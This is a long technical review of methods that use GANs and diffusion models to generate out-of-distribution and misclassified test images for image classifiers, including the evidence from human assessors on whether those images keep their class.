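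$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| \hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{hw} \right\|_2^2$$

Layer $l$ produces a list of numbers at each of $H_l \times W_l$ positions in the image, and $\hat{y}$ is that list scaled so that its squares sum to 1. Identical lists add nothing to the distance, while lists whose nonzero entries are in entirely different places, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a squared difference of 2.

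To test whether such distances match human judgement, Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed people a patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. Distances computed from standard classification networks matched people's choices 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 63% for a pixel-by-pixel distance. People matched one another only 74% of the time. The patches were just 64 pixels across, so that people would judge low-level appearance rather than what the picture showed. That suits Mukhoti and colleagues, who want to measure appearance separately from content.

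However, those people compared distorted copies of one patch, while the near OOD generator has no original to copy. Its loss averages the distance between generated images and training images drawn independently of them, and this average is lowest for a blend. Suppose half the training images have the features (1, 0) at some position and the other half (0, 1). A generated image that copies the first kind has squared distances of 0 and 2, which average 1. One with the features (0.71, 0.71) has a squared distance of 0.59 from both kinds, which is better than a copy of either. The LPIPS term therefore pulls images towards the average features of the training data, and only the GAN's discriminator rewards them for resembling photographs.

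### Disagreement as a sign of an unknown class

To judge content, Mukhoti and colleagues use an ensemble, a group of classifiers trained on the same data. They measure how much its members disagree, using an estimate of mutual information (MI):

$$\text{MI}(x) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_t$ is the vector of class probabilities from member $t$, and $T$ is the number of members. The entropy $H$ is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. MI is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.

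With two members and two classes, if one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other predicts (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so MI is the difference, 0.368 nats. If both members predict (0.9, 0.1), the average is the same as each prediction, so MI is 0. MI is also 0 if both predict (0.5, 0.5), because the members are unsure but don't disagree.

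MI estimates how much an image's label would reveal about a network's weights. The label of an ordinary cat would reveal little about a cat classifier's weights, so MI should be low for known classes and high for new ones. But an unusual cat can also have high MI. As Mukhoti and colleagues mention in a footnote to their 2022 preprint, researchers also use MI to pick which unlabelled images are most worth labelling.

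MI can also be low for real OOD images. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) used the MI of five ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes as a detection score. On iNaturalist photographs, MI had an FPR95 of 90%, compared with 59% for the entropy of a single network. All five networks were unsure about many of the OOD images, which limits how confidently they can disagree. MI worked best on ImageNet-O, which Xia and Bouganis attribute to its creators choosing photographs that a classifier got confidently wrong.

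### The two generator losses

The near OOD generator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))] + \lambda_p\, \mathbb{E}_{x,z}[\text{LPIPS}(x, G(z))] - \lambda_s\, \mathbb{E}_{z}[\text{MI}(G(z))]$$

The first term is the standard GAN loss. It and the LPIPS term push the generated images towards the training data, while the MI term rewards images on which the ensemble's members disagree. The ensemble stays fixed while the GAN trains, whereas the classifier in Lee and colleagues' method is trained together with the GAN.

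The two methods also favor different images. Lee and colleagues' method rewards a pen stroke that leaves a digit classifier unsure about all ten digits, and largely rejects a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9. Under the MI term, the stroke scores zero if every ensemble member is equally unsure. The halfway shape can score up to 0.69 nats, which happens when half the members are certain it is a 4 and the other half are certain it is a 9.

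The shifted generator starts from a training image $x$ and alters it. It is based on Pix-2-Pix, a GAN for turning one image into another, and it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}[\log(1 - D(x, G(x,z)))] - \lambda_p\, \mathbb{E}_{x,z}[\text{LPIPS}(x, G(x,z))] + \lambda_s\, \mathbb{E}_{x,z}[\text{MI}(G(x,z))]$$

The LPIPS and MI terms have swapped signs, so the objective rewards this generator for changing the image's features and keeping the ensemble in agreement. The discriminator takes pairs of images and learns to accept only a training image paired with itself, which limits how far the output can drift from the original. Here LPIPS does compare an image with an altered version of itself, as in the study of human judgements.

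The shifted loss does not use the correct label. If the generator alters an image of a dog until every member classifies it as a cat, MI is as low as if they all still classified it as a dog.

### What the filter keeps

For near OOD images, Mukhoti and colleagues fixed $\lambda_p$ at 1 and tried 11 values of $\lambda_s$ from 0.5 to 3. They pooled the output of all the GANs and kept only images whose MI fell within a certain range. They chose the lower limit to minimise overlap with real validation images, and set the upper limit 0.4 higher to remove images that look too different from the training data. The range was 0.1 to 0.5 for MNIST, 0.2 to 0.6 for CIFAR-10, and 0.4 to 0.8 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

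The ImageNet ensemble consists of only three fairly small networks: ResNet-18, MobileNet-v3 and EfficientNet-B0. The table shows how the filter would treat some simple cases, assuming the limits are in nats.

| Predictions of the three members | MI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All certain of "bagel" | 0 | Discarded |
| All split evenly between "bagel" and "pretzel" | 0 | Discarded |
| Two certain of "bagel", one certain of "pretzel" | 0.64 | Kept |
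| Each certain of a different class | 1.10 | Discarded |

The first row covers real bagels, which should be removed, but also anything that all three networks misclassify as a bagel. That probably includes a convincing donut, since the vision transformer that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested on NINCO often classified donuts as bagels. The filter therefore removes images on which all its members are confidently wrong. These errors would matter most in use, because an ensemble gives no warning of them, and they are the kind ConfGAN is designed to find.

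The filter can also keep images it should discard. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, and small networks often confuse similar ones. If two members label a generated dog a husky and the third labels it a malamute, the image passes, even though any person would see a dog of a known breed. A stronger classifier that recognised the husky would then be penalised for a correct answer.

### Checks on the generated images

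In one of two checks on the CIFAR-10 images, Mukhoti and colleagues assessed content by comparing a second ensemble's predictions with the class each image came from. The predictions broadly matched that class for shifted images but were mostly wrong for near OOD images.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The second ensemble used different trained networks with the same six designs as the first, so the two probably share many weaknesses. And a wrong prediction doesn't show that an image belongs to no class. If the generator starts from "cat" and produces an image of a dog, the ensemble will classify it as "dog", and the check will count this as a sign that the image is OOD.

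They measured appearance with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which they had not used in training. The near OOD images were much closer to CIFAR-10 than SVHN's house numbers are, and slightly closer than CIFAR-100. The shifted images were further from CIFAR-10 than most, but not all, of the standard corruptions, such as noise and blur. Because the distance compares whole collections of images, it is a poor guide to whether any single picture makes sense.

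Most of the near OOD images apparently don't show a real object. Mukhoti and colleagues describe the ImageNet ones as patches of the original class in an odd order, which makes the object unrecognisable. They argue that a test image doesn't have to show a real object, as long as it looks like the training data and belongs to none of the classes.

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports that people checked the images systematically, so the contamination rate is unknown. A rate of 23% could limit even a perfect detector to an AUROC of about 88.5%, and the best detector in the ImageNet tests reached 88.6%. The description of jumbled patches suggests a much lower rate, but that description is based on samples the researchers looked at themselves.

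### How detectors did on the near OOD images

On the small datasets, the generated images were much harder to detect than the usual test images. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, plain confidence had an AUROC of 99.5% on SVHN, 98.2% on CIFAR-100 and 87.1% on the generated images. For a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, its AUROC was 99.1% on pictures of clothes and 72.8% on the generated images.

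For ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues tested four vision transformers and two convolutional networks. In the transformers' names, B and L stand for the base and large sizes, and the number is the width in pixels of the squares the network divides an image into. The table gives AUROC for plain confidence.

| Network | ImageNet-O | Species | OpenImage-O | Textures | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
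| ViT-B/16 | 82.1% | 59.8% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 75.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 76.0% | 53.4% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 74.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.7% | 64.1% | 93.3% | 95.8% | 82.6% |
| ViT-L/32 | 86.9% | 56.6% | 88.6% | 90.3% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 52.8% | 51.3% | 58.2% | 61.4% | 53.4% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 55.3% |

For the transformers, the generated set is harder than every hand-made set except Species, a collection of photographs of living things. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet classes in 57% of the Species images they sampled, and this contamination accounts for much of Species' difficulty. If ViT-B/16 cannot tell the contaminated images from ordinary ImageNet photographs, its AUROC on the other 43% would be about 73%, close to the 75.7% on the generated set.

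In the paper's table, AUROC was higher on the generated images than on ImageNet-O for five of the 12 combinations of convolutional network and detector, by at most 1.1 points. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that every network and detector did worse on the generated images than on any hand-made set other than Species.

Such small differences mean little, because the convolutional networks are near chance on most of the sets. Their scores are also strangely low. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 using plain confidence averages 85.2% AUROC on iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Even with a perfect score on iNaturalist, it would still have averaged 78% on the other two, where Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50 averaged 60%. The two networks were trained differently, since Zhang and colleagues' classifies 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly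 and Mukhoti and colleagues' classifies 80.9%. The training that raised accuracy may have made confidence a worse detection score.

Some of the transformer figures also changed between versions of the paper. For ViT-B/16 with plain confidence, Mukhoti and colleagues reported 88.1% on ImageNet-O and 79.7% on the generated images in the preprint. A year later, they reported 82.1% and 75.7%. The figures for entropy stayed the same. The generated set is harder than ImageNet-O in both versions, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

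### Overconfidence on the shifted images

A classifier should still recognise a shifted image, so Mukhoti and colleagues measure how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Images are grouped by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between a group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident on 100 images and gets 70 right, and 60% confident on another 100 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, so ECE is 10%.

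| Network | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C, worst corruption | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Generated shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 3.6% | 18.6% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 26.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3.7% | 19.2% | 23.1% | 17.6% | 29.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 2.4% | 13.4% | 12.7% | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | 2.5% | 15.8% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 23.5% |

ImageNet-C contains images with corruptions such as noise and blur, applied here at full strength. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are hard to classify, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. Every network had its largest error on the generated shift, and the networks were consistently overconfident on it.

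The loss explains this result. The ensemble usually starts out confident and in agreement on a real photograph, and the generator can most easily keep MI low by preserving that confidence. The LPIPS term also rewards the generator for changing the features that networks use to recognise objects, so accuracy falls while confidence stays high. When Mukhoti and colleagues compared the generated shift with ImageNet-C at equal amounts of pixel change, the generated shift had the largest LPIPS distance. It is more like an attack on neural networks than like bad weather or a dirty lens, so the ECE of 26% does not predict calibration error in ordinary use.

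The CIFAR-10 results raise doubt about whether the shifted images keep their class. Six convolutional networks had ECEs between 50% and 56%. If these networks were overconfident throughout, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so each can have labelled no more than about half the images correctly. Yet the evidence that the images keep their class is that an ensemble of the same six designs mostly labelled them correctly. Averaging the networks may have recovered many labels that single networks missed, but a person looking at the images could have checked their classes more directly.

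### Do detectors keep the same order?

If a generated test set ranks detectors in the same order as hand-made test sets do, a developer could use it to choose a detector without needing an OOD dataset.

For each transformer, Mukhoti and colleagues compared plain confidence, entropy, the largest logit, energy, and the entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction. For the convolutional networks, they added Mahalanobis distance. For each of the six networks, the detectors ranked in the same order on all five test sets.

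Comparing across networks is a stricter test. The next table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each pair of test sets over the 20 combinations of four transformers and five detectors, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It excludes the convolutional networks because they score far lower on every set and would raise all the correlations.

| | ImageNet-O | Species | OpenImage-O | Textures |
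|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet-O | | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Species | | | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| OpenImage-O | | | | 0.95 |

The ranking on the generated set agrees with the rankings on the hand-made sets about as well as those agree with one another, and it agrees with the ImageNet-O ranking better than the rankings on the other three hand-made sets do. Individual ranks can still differ a lot between sets. For example, the ensemble of ViT-B/32 networks ranks sixth of 20 on the generated images but fourteenth on ImageNet-O.

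A training experiment also supports the claim. Mukhoti and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with no outliers, or with outliers from SVHN, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet or 500 ImageNet classes. For both network designs they tried, these five classifiers ranked in the same order on the generated images as on photographs of places and of textures.

The same experiment strengthens the case for training on generated images, because it compares them with stronger real-image alternatives than the preprint did. A ResNet-50 trained with generated near-OOD images as outliers had an AUROC of 75.8% on places and 74.9% on textures. Using 50,000 photographs from the 500 ImageNet classes as outliers instead gave 76.4% and 74.9%, and training without outliers gave 71.2% and 68.7%.

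### Too few kinds of detector

The agreement between test sets is less impressive because the detectors are so similar. All five that Mukhoti and colleagues used with the ImageNet transformers are computed from the same class scores. In every network, the ensemble ranked first, followed by energy and the largest logit in varying order, then entropy, then confidence. Mahalanobis distance uses features instead, but they tested it only on the two convolutional networks, where it came last on every test set.

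Adding feature-based detectors can change the order. *WDiscOOD*, a 2023 paper on another detector, reports that with a ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance beat energy on ImageNet-O (94.2% against 93.4% AUROC) but lost on photographs of places (89.6% against 91.0%). Zhang and colleagues found larger reversals with a ResNet-50. ViM beat plain confidence on far OOD sets (92.7% against 85.2%) but lost on near ones (72.1% against 76.0%). The hand-made sets rank the detectors differently, so no generated set could match both orders.

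Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR results show the same thing. They compared confidence with Mahalanobis distance on ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ten trained on CIFAR-100, using two real OOD sets for each training set. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the generated images gave the same ranking of the two detectors as a real set in 12 of 20 comparisons, little better than chance. For the CIFAR-100 networks, they did so in 17 of 20. The two real sets gave the same ranking as each other for only 13 of the 20 trained networks. The generated images are therefore about as good a guide to a real test set as another real test set is, but neither is very reliable for comparing detectors of different kinds.

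The filter might also favour ensembles in the test, because it uses an ensemble itself. The entropy of an averaged prediction is never lower than MI, so the filter guarantees that its own ensemble has an entropy of at least 0.4 on every ImageNet image it keeps. The entropy is often lower on real photographs. The ensembles under test contain five networks of one design, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, but they might still benefit if their networks disagree about the same images as the filter's networks do.

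The results show no sign of this unfair advantage. Averaged over the six networks, using an ensemble instead of a single network's entropy raised AUROC by 6.1 points on the generated images, compared with 6.9 on ImageNet-O, 9.8 on Species, 6.1 on OpenImage-O and 4.6 on Textures. The comparison is rough because scores near 100% have little room to rise, but an advantage of more than a few points would probably be visible.

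### Choosing a detector and predicting its errors

Even with a perfect ranking of detectors, a developer would not know how often a given detector will fail. Using plain confidence, ViT-B/16 scores 75.7% on the generated images and from 59.8% to 90.8% on the hand-made sets. To decide whether a detector is good enough to use, or where to set its threshold, a developer needs images like those it will be used on.

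Mukhoti and colleagues see the method as most useful for new kinds of training data that have no established OOD test sets. It would save the most work there, but its rankings are also hardest to check. All their evidence comes from handwritten digits and everyday photographs, which already have hand-made sets for comparison. With X-rays or satellite images, a developer would have to trust that the ensemble's disagreements still identify images outside the known classes, or ask an expert to check the images.

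## What people see in generated test images

Mukhoti and colleagues do not report having people systematically check what their generated images show. Researchers who use GANs to look for ordinary classification errors commonly do such checks. Both kinds of test depend on accurate image labels. A test for classification errors needs images that clearly belong to a known class but that the classifier mislabels, while an OOD test needs images that belong to no known class.

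### The classifier's error or the generator's

A generator may not draw the class that a tester requests. Suppose a tester uses a GAN to generate 10,000 handwritten 3s, but 2% of the images are not 3s. A classifier that mislabels 1% of genuine 3s makes 98 errors on the other 9,800. If it labels the 200 failed images correctly, its labels differ from the requested one 298 times, and two-thirds of these apparent errors are the generator's. If the classifier instead mislabels 10% of genuine 3s, the generator's share falls to 17%.

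Searching for images on which the classifier disagrees with the requested label adds to the problem, because the search can find both kinds of mistake.

A tester has no independent source for the right answer to a new input, which software engineers call the oracle problem. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) explain in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* that most methods avoid this problem by changing a labelled photograph so little that its label should still hold. These methods can therefore find only errors that small changes cause.

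### Searching for digits and faces that a classifier gets wrong

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) generated new images and relied on people to identify the failures. An unrestricted adversarial example is an image that people recognise and a classifier gets wrong, however much it differs from any real photograph.

Their generator takes a class as well as a latent vector. To get a 3 that a classifier labels as an 8, they start from a random latent vector $z^0$ and adjust $z$ to minimise

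$$-\log f(y_t\,|\,G(z,y_s)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\} - \lambda_2 \log c(y_s\,|\,G(z,y_s))$$

Here $y_s$ is the requested class (3), $y_t$ is the wrong answer (8), $f$ is the probability from the classifier under test, and $c$ is the probability from a second classifier, trained alongside the GAN. The first term is small when the tested classifier is confident that the image is an 8. The second term keeps each of the $m$ latent numbers near its starting value, which keeps the searches from all ending at the same image. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a number that moves by 0.05 adds nothing to the sum, while one that moves by 0.3 adds 0.2.

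The third term rewards images that the second classifier still classifies as a 3. But Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to zero in all their MNIST experiments, so the loss did not directly test whether the generated images still showed the requested digit.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, labelled each image, and the majority vote decided its label. Workers could answer "N/A" if an image showed no class. On real MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the recorded label 99.6% of the time.

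In their first experiment, Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers that were mathematically proven to resist small pixel changes. They made 1,000 misclassified images of each digit for each classifier. People saw the requested digit in 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. The rate was over 96% for 8s but only 48% and 57% for 1s, perhaps because a 1 has so few strokes that a small change makes it look like something else.

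In a second experiment, the search had to make the classifiers give a particular wrong answer. These classifiers had been trained on altered images to resist small pixel changes. The table shows the share of images that kept the requested class, with and without slight pixel noise.

| Images | GAN only | GAN and pixel noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 84.2% | 91.6% |
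| CelebA faces (male or female) | 91.1% | 86.7% |

These majority votes were often split, with all five workers agreeing on only about half of the images. Song and colleagues had also chosen datasets they expected workers to find easy, and avoided CIFAR-10 because its labels are more ambiguous.

They offer a theoretical reason to attribute most disagreements to classifier errors. A generator turns a short latent vector into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. For random linear functions, they prove an upper limit on the average change per output, and this limit falls when there are fewer inputs or more outputs. If trained networks behave similarly, a small step in latent space should change the classifier's scores more than the picture. But trained networks are not random, and the average change per pixel doesn't reliably measure changes in what an image shows,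 since adding one short bar can turn a 1 into a 7 without changing most of the pixels.

### Changing features inside the generator

Classifiers can mislabel generated images that people recognise, so they are an imperfect substitute for human judges. Song and colleagues gave five other networks the MNIST images whose labels people had confirmed. Three labelled 93% to 95% of the images correctly, but the other two labelled only 77% and 84% correctly. A classifier and a generator can also agree on a label that people reject.

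In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) used BigGAN, a GAN that produces images of a requested ImageNet class. They kept only the images to which the classifier gave the requested label, then asked five people to vote on each. In a typical experiment, the majority rejected 53 of 192 images (28%) before any search for errors had begun.

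Their method, Feature Perturbations, then changes the numbers that the generator's layers compute while producing an image. Changes to early layers affect large features such as shape and position, and changes to later layers affect texture. The search allows increasingly large changes until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. In one example, the method changed the classifier's answer from "volcano" to "goldfish" on an image that people would still call a volcano. The changes included darkening the sky, adding an eruption of lava and altering the texture of the trees.

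In their 2021 paper, Dunn and colleagues cite their earlier experiments as showing that around 80% of altered images keep their class. In the 2020 procedure, people judged an altered image only if they had accepted the original. If the 80% also covers only those images, a tester who didn't check the originals first could expect only about 58% (0.72 × 0.80) of the altered images to show the requested class.

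### Five tools and 220 assessors

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared five tools that generate misclassified images. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter the pixels of a real image. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and moves its lines. Feature Perturbations and Sinvad use generative models.

In the study, an image is valid if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels, and it preserves its label if that label is the class the tool started from. For example, if the tool starts from a 5 and produces a clear 3, the image is valid but doesn't preserve its label.

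Each tool made 100 images from the digit 5 for MNIST, another 100 for SVHN, and 20 images of pizza for ImageNet (except DeepJanus, which cannot generate photographs). Two of the 220 participants judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two judges disagreed. The table covers the tools with generative models.

| Tool and images | Generative model | Assessors agreed | Valid, of those agreed | Label preserved, of those valid |
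|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Perturbations, MNIST | GAN | 94 of 100 | 99% | 54% |
| Feature Perturbations, SVHN | GAN | 75 of 100 | 81% | 46% |
| Feature Perturbations, ImageNet | GAN (BigGAN) | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Sinvad, MNIST | Autoencoder | 96 of 100 | 100% | 58% |
| Sinvad, SVHN | Autoencoder | 74 of 100 | 90% | 9% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | GAN (BigGAN) | 10 of 20 | 60% | 83% |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from fewer images than readers might assume. On SVHN, Feature Perturbations made 100 images that the classifier mislabelled. Both assessors saw a digit in 61 of them and still saw a 5 in 28, so people confirmed only 28 of the 100 apparent errors.

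The GAN accounts for only part of this loss. DLFuzz changes real photographs only slightly, but only 50% of its valid SVHN images preserved their label. SVHN photographs are small and blurry and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so people may disagree with the recorded label even before a tool changes the image. The MNIST results are much stronger evidence against Feature Perturbations, which preserved 54% of labels there, compared with 99% for DLFuzz.

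On SVHN, Sinvad used a variational autoencoder, as it did in *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020), so its 9% there is not evidence about GANs. Kang and colleagues also wanted some images that even people would find hard to classify, so a low rate of label preservation is partly by design. Riccio and Tonella added BigGAN so that Sinvad could handle ImageNet.

The 60% for that version is based on only 10 images. The assessors saw 20 pizzas, agreed on 10, and judged 6 of those valid. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and another class might give a different result. Feature Perturbations did much better with the same GAN. Riccio and Tonella think this is because it keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training, while Sinvad doesn't.

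Song and colleagues had much more success with the digit 5, with 86% and 90% of their images keeping their class. Their search stayed near its starting point and attacked different classifiers. The classifier matters because a search has to move further to fool a good one. Riccio and Tonella had earlier found that images made to fool a good classifier were more likely to be invalid than images made to fool a poor one.

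### Automatic validators

Checking images by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both are OOD detectors that use a variational autoencoder trained to rebuild the classifier's training images. They reject any new image that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. DAIV sets its threshold using a second dataset from outside the training classes. SelfOracle uses only the training data, and Riccio and Tonella set its threshold to reject about 0.01% of normal images.

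The validators agreed with people on 78% of images overall, but they failed in opposite ways on ImageNet and MNIST. On ImageNet, both accepted all 80 generated images, including six that people judged invalid. ImageNet is so varied that the autoencoders had learned to rebuild almost any combination of edges and textures, whether or not it formed an object. On MNIST, both rejected most of the DeepXplore images that people could read, because the images' backgrounds were not completely black.

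Neither validator checks the label. A 5 that has become a perfect 3 looks just like the training data, so a validator should accept it.

More recent validators use some human help. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) combine several measures of how much an altered image differs from another, and have people label some of the images. They report that their method's average accuracy is at least 12.9% better than that of the methods they compared it with. A GAN image made from scratch has no original photograph to compare it with in this way.

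### GANs and diffusion models under the same search

The tools in Riccio and Tonella's study differ in both their generative models and their search methods. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used the same search method with variational autoencoders, GANs and a diffusion model (Stable Diffusion).

For each model and task, they generated 100 starting images and discarded any that the classifier already got wrong. A genetic algorithm then kept 25 variants of each latent vector. Each round, it selected the 10 variants closest to causing an error and combined and altered them to make 15 new ones. It kept the latent numbers within their usual range and stopped at the first misclassified image or after 250 rounds. The 364 assessors again worked in pairs. The table gives the number of images at each stage for the larger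 of two step sizes.

| Images | GAN: misclassified | GAN: valid | GAN: label preserved | Diffusion: misclassified | Diffusion: valid | Diffusion: label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96 | 67 | 42 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69 | 22 | 5 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 85 | 71 | 23 | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 99 | 86 | 44 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

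The GANs did better than the diffusion model on digits but worse on photographs. On CIFAR-10, people confirmed 5 of the GAN's 69 apparent errors and 37 of the diffusion model's 87. (According to the paper's text, the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels here, but the counts in its table differ by a factor of about seven.) The result for SVHN depends on the step size. With smaller steps, the diffusion model preserved 15 labels and the GAN preserved 5.

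Even with the diffusion model, people did not see a teddy bear in nearly half of the images meant to show one. Almost all of these images were valid, so people still usually saw a real object.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model type. Stable Diffusion had already trained on a huge collection of images, and Maryam and colleagues trained it further on pizzas and teddy bears separately. It also received a text prompt naming the class for each image. The GANs learned only from the classifier's training data, and those for the three smaller datasets had a fairly simple design.

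GANs are much faster than diffusion models. On ImageNet, BigGAN took about 0.02 seconds per image and Stable Diffusion about 1.9. With the larger steps, finding one misclassified pizza image took an average of 48 rounds with BigGAN (roughly 25 seconds) and 13 rounds with Stable Diffusion (roughly 10 minutes).

### Later attempts to preserve the class

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that uses StyleGAN. StyleGAN's latent vector has a separate part for each layer of the generator, so Mimicry can change an object's shape without changing its colour. Mimicry finds the class that the classifier ranks second for an image, say "truck" for a car, and mixes in the latent vector of a truck until the classifier gives the two classes nearly equal scores. Human assessors judged more of Mimicry's images valid than of Sinvad's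 or DeepJanus's.

In a follow-up, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pulled each latent vector $w$ towards the average $\bar{w}$ before the search:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

With $\psi = 0.6$, a number that was 2 above average ends up 1.2 above it, which makes the images more typical. On MNIST, the share of misclassified images that people accepted as showing their class rose from 44% without this change to 80% with it. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 52% to 68%. The images also became more alike. On MNIST, their average LPIPS distance from one another fell from 0.194 to 0.152.

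Each of these percentages comes from only 25 images, so the rise on CIFAR-10, from 13 images to 17, could easily be chance. The two assessors knew the intended class and answered only yes or no. This may make it easier to accept a doubtful image than choosing from ten digits, as Song and colleagues' workers did.

Editing a real photograph keeps the class more reliably than a GAN search does. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that edits ImageNet photographs with a diffusion model, and people found that 299 of 300 randomly sampled edited images had kept their label. The comparison favours editing, though, because the studies of GAN searches looked only at images that a classifier had mislabelled, which are the ones most likely to have lost their class.

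### When an image should show no known class

An OOD test has the opposite requirement. The table shows how the same image would count in each kind of test if a tool started from an image of the digit 5.

| What people see | Test for classification errors | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| A 5 | Usable | Contamination |
| A clear 3 | Wrong label | Contamination |
| No digit | Invalid | Usable |
| They disagree | Best left out | Best left out |

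A tool that fails to preserve labels isn't necessarily good at producing OOD images. On SVHN, more than half of the valid images from Feature Perturbations no longer showed a 5, but they all still showed a digit. Of the 75 images on which assessors agreed, only the 14 invalid ones could go into an OOD test for a digit classifier.

The rates in these studies also can't serve as estimates of contamination in Mukhoti and colleagues' near OOD images, because the tools studied here try to stay within a class, while Mukhoti and colleagues reward their generator for images on which classifiers disagree. Sinvad's four invalid pizzas do look similar to the jumbled class patches from Mukhoti and colleagues' GAN, however, since Riccio and Tonella describe such images as incoherent patches of unrelated elements.

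The warning about automatic validators applies even more strongly to OOD tests built from the images a validator rejects. On MNIST, the assessors agreed on 138 of the images that DAIV rejected, and they saw a digit in all of them. On SVHN, they saw a digit in 78 of 118 such images. On ImageNet, the validators rejected nothing, so the test would be empty.

People can judge whether a generated image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if they are asked the right question. An image that they say is not a pizza may still show another ImageNet class. Maryam and colleagues let assessors choose from nine ImageNet classes, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects", but "another real-world object" could mean any of the remaining 991 classes or something outside them all. Song and colleagues offered every class and an "N/A" option, which would work for an OOD test with ten classes but not with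 a thousand.

A majority vote may also be too lenient. If two of five people see a 7 and three see no digit, the majority answer is "N/A", but a classifier that answers "7" has not clearly made a mistake. Two recent projects record such doubts. The labelling instructions for *CNS-Bench* (2025), a set of generated images with effects such as snow, include a "partly class" option. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports an ambiguity score, the share of images for which people are unsure whether the original class remains. An OOD test could leave out images that people label "partly class" or are unsure about.

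People can estimate contamination, the share of test images that show a known class, by checking a random sample. If they find no known class in 300 images, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The sample has to come from the final test set, after any search or filter, because selection can greatly increase contamination.

Pulling latent vectors towards the average could help or harm an OOD test, depending on the GAN's training data. For a test of a traffic-sign classifier, a GAN trained on shop signs should produce more typical shop signs, which suits the test. A GAN trained on the traffic signs themselves should produce more recognisable traffic signs, which are less likely to be OOD.

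Human judgement also can't show how familiar an image is to a network. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) reports that classifiers trained to tell generated images from real ones can still do so from their pixels. A detector might therefore reject a near OOD image because of traces left by the generator, and the test would count this as recognising an unknown class.

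Shifted images have to keep their class, so the evidence on label preservation applies directly to Mukhoti and colleagues' shifted CIFAR-10 images, whose classes they checked only with an ensemble. In Maryam and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, 5 of 69 images were confirmed, but those images came from a different GAN and a search for errors, so the rate for shifted images could be far higher. A few hundred human judgements would be enough to measure it.
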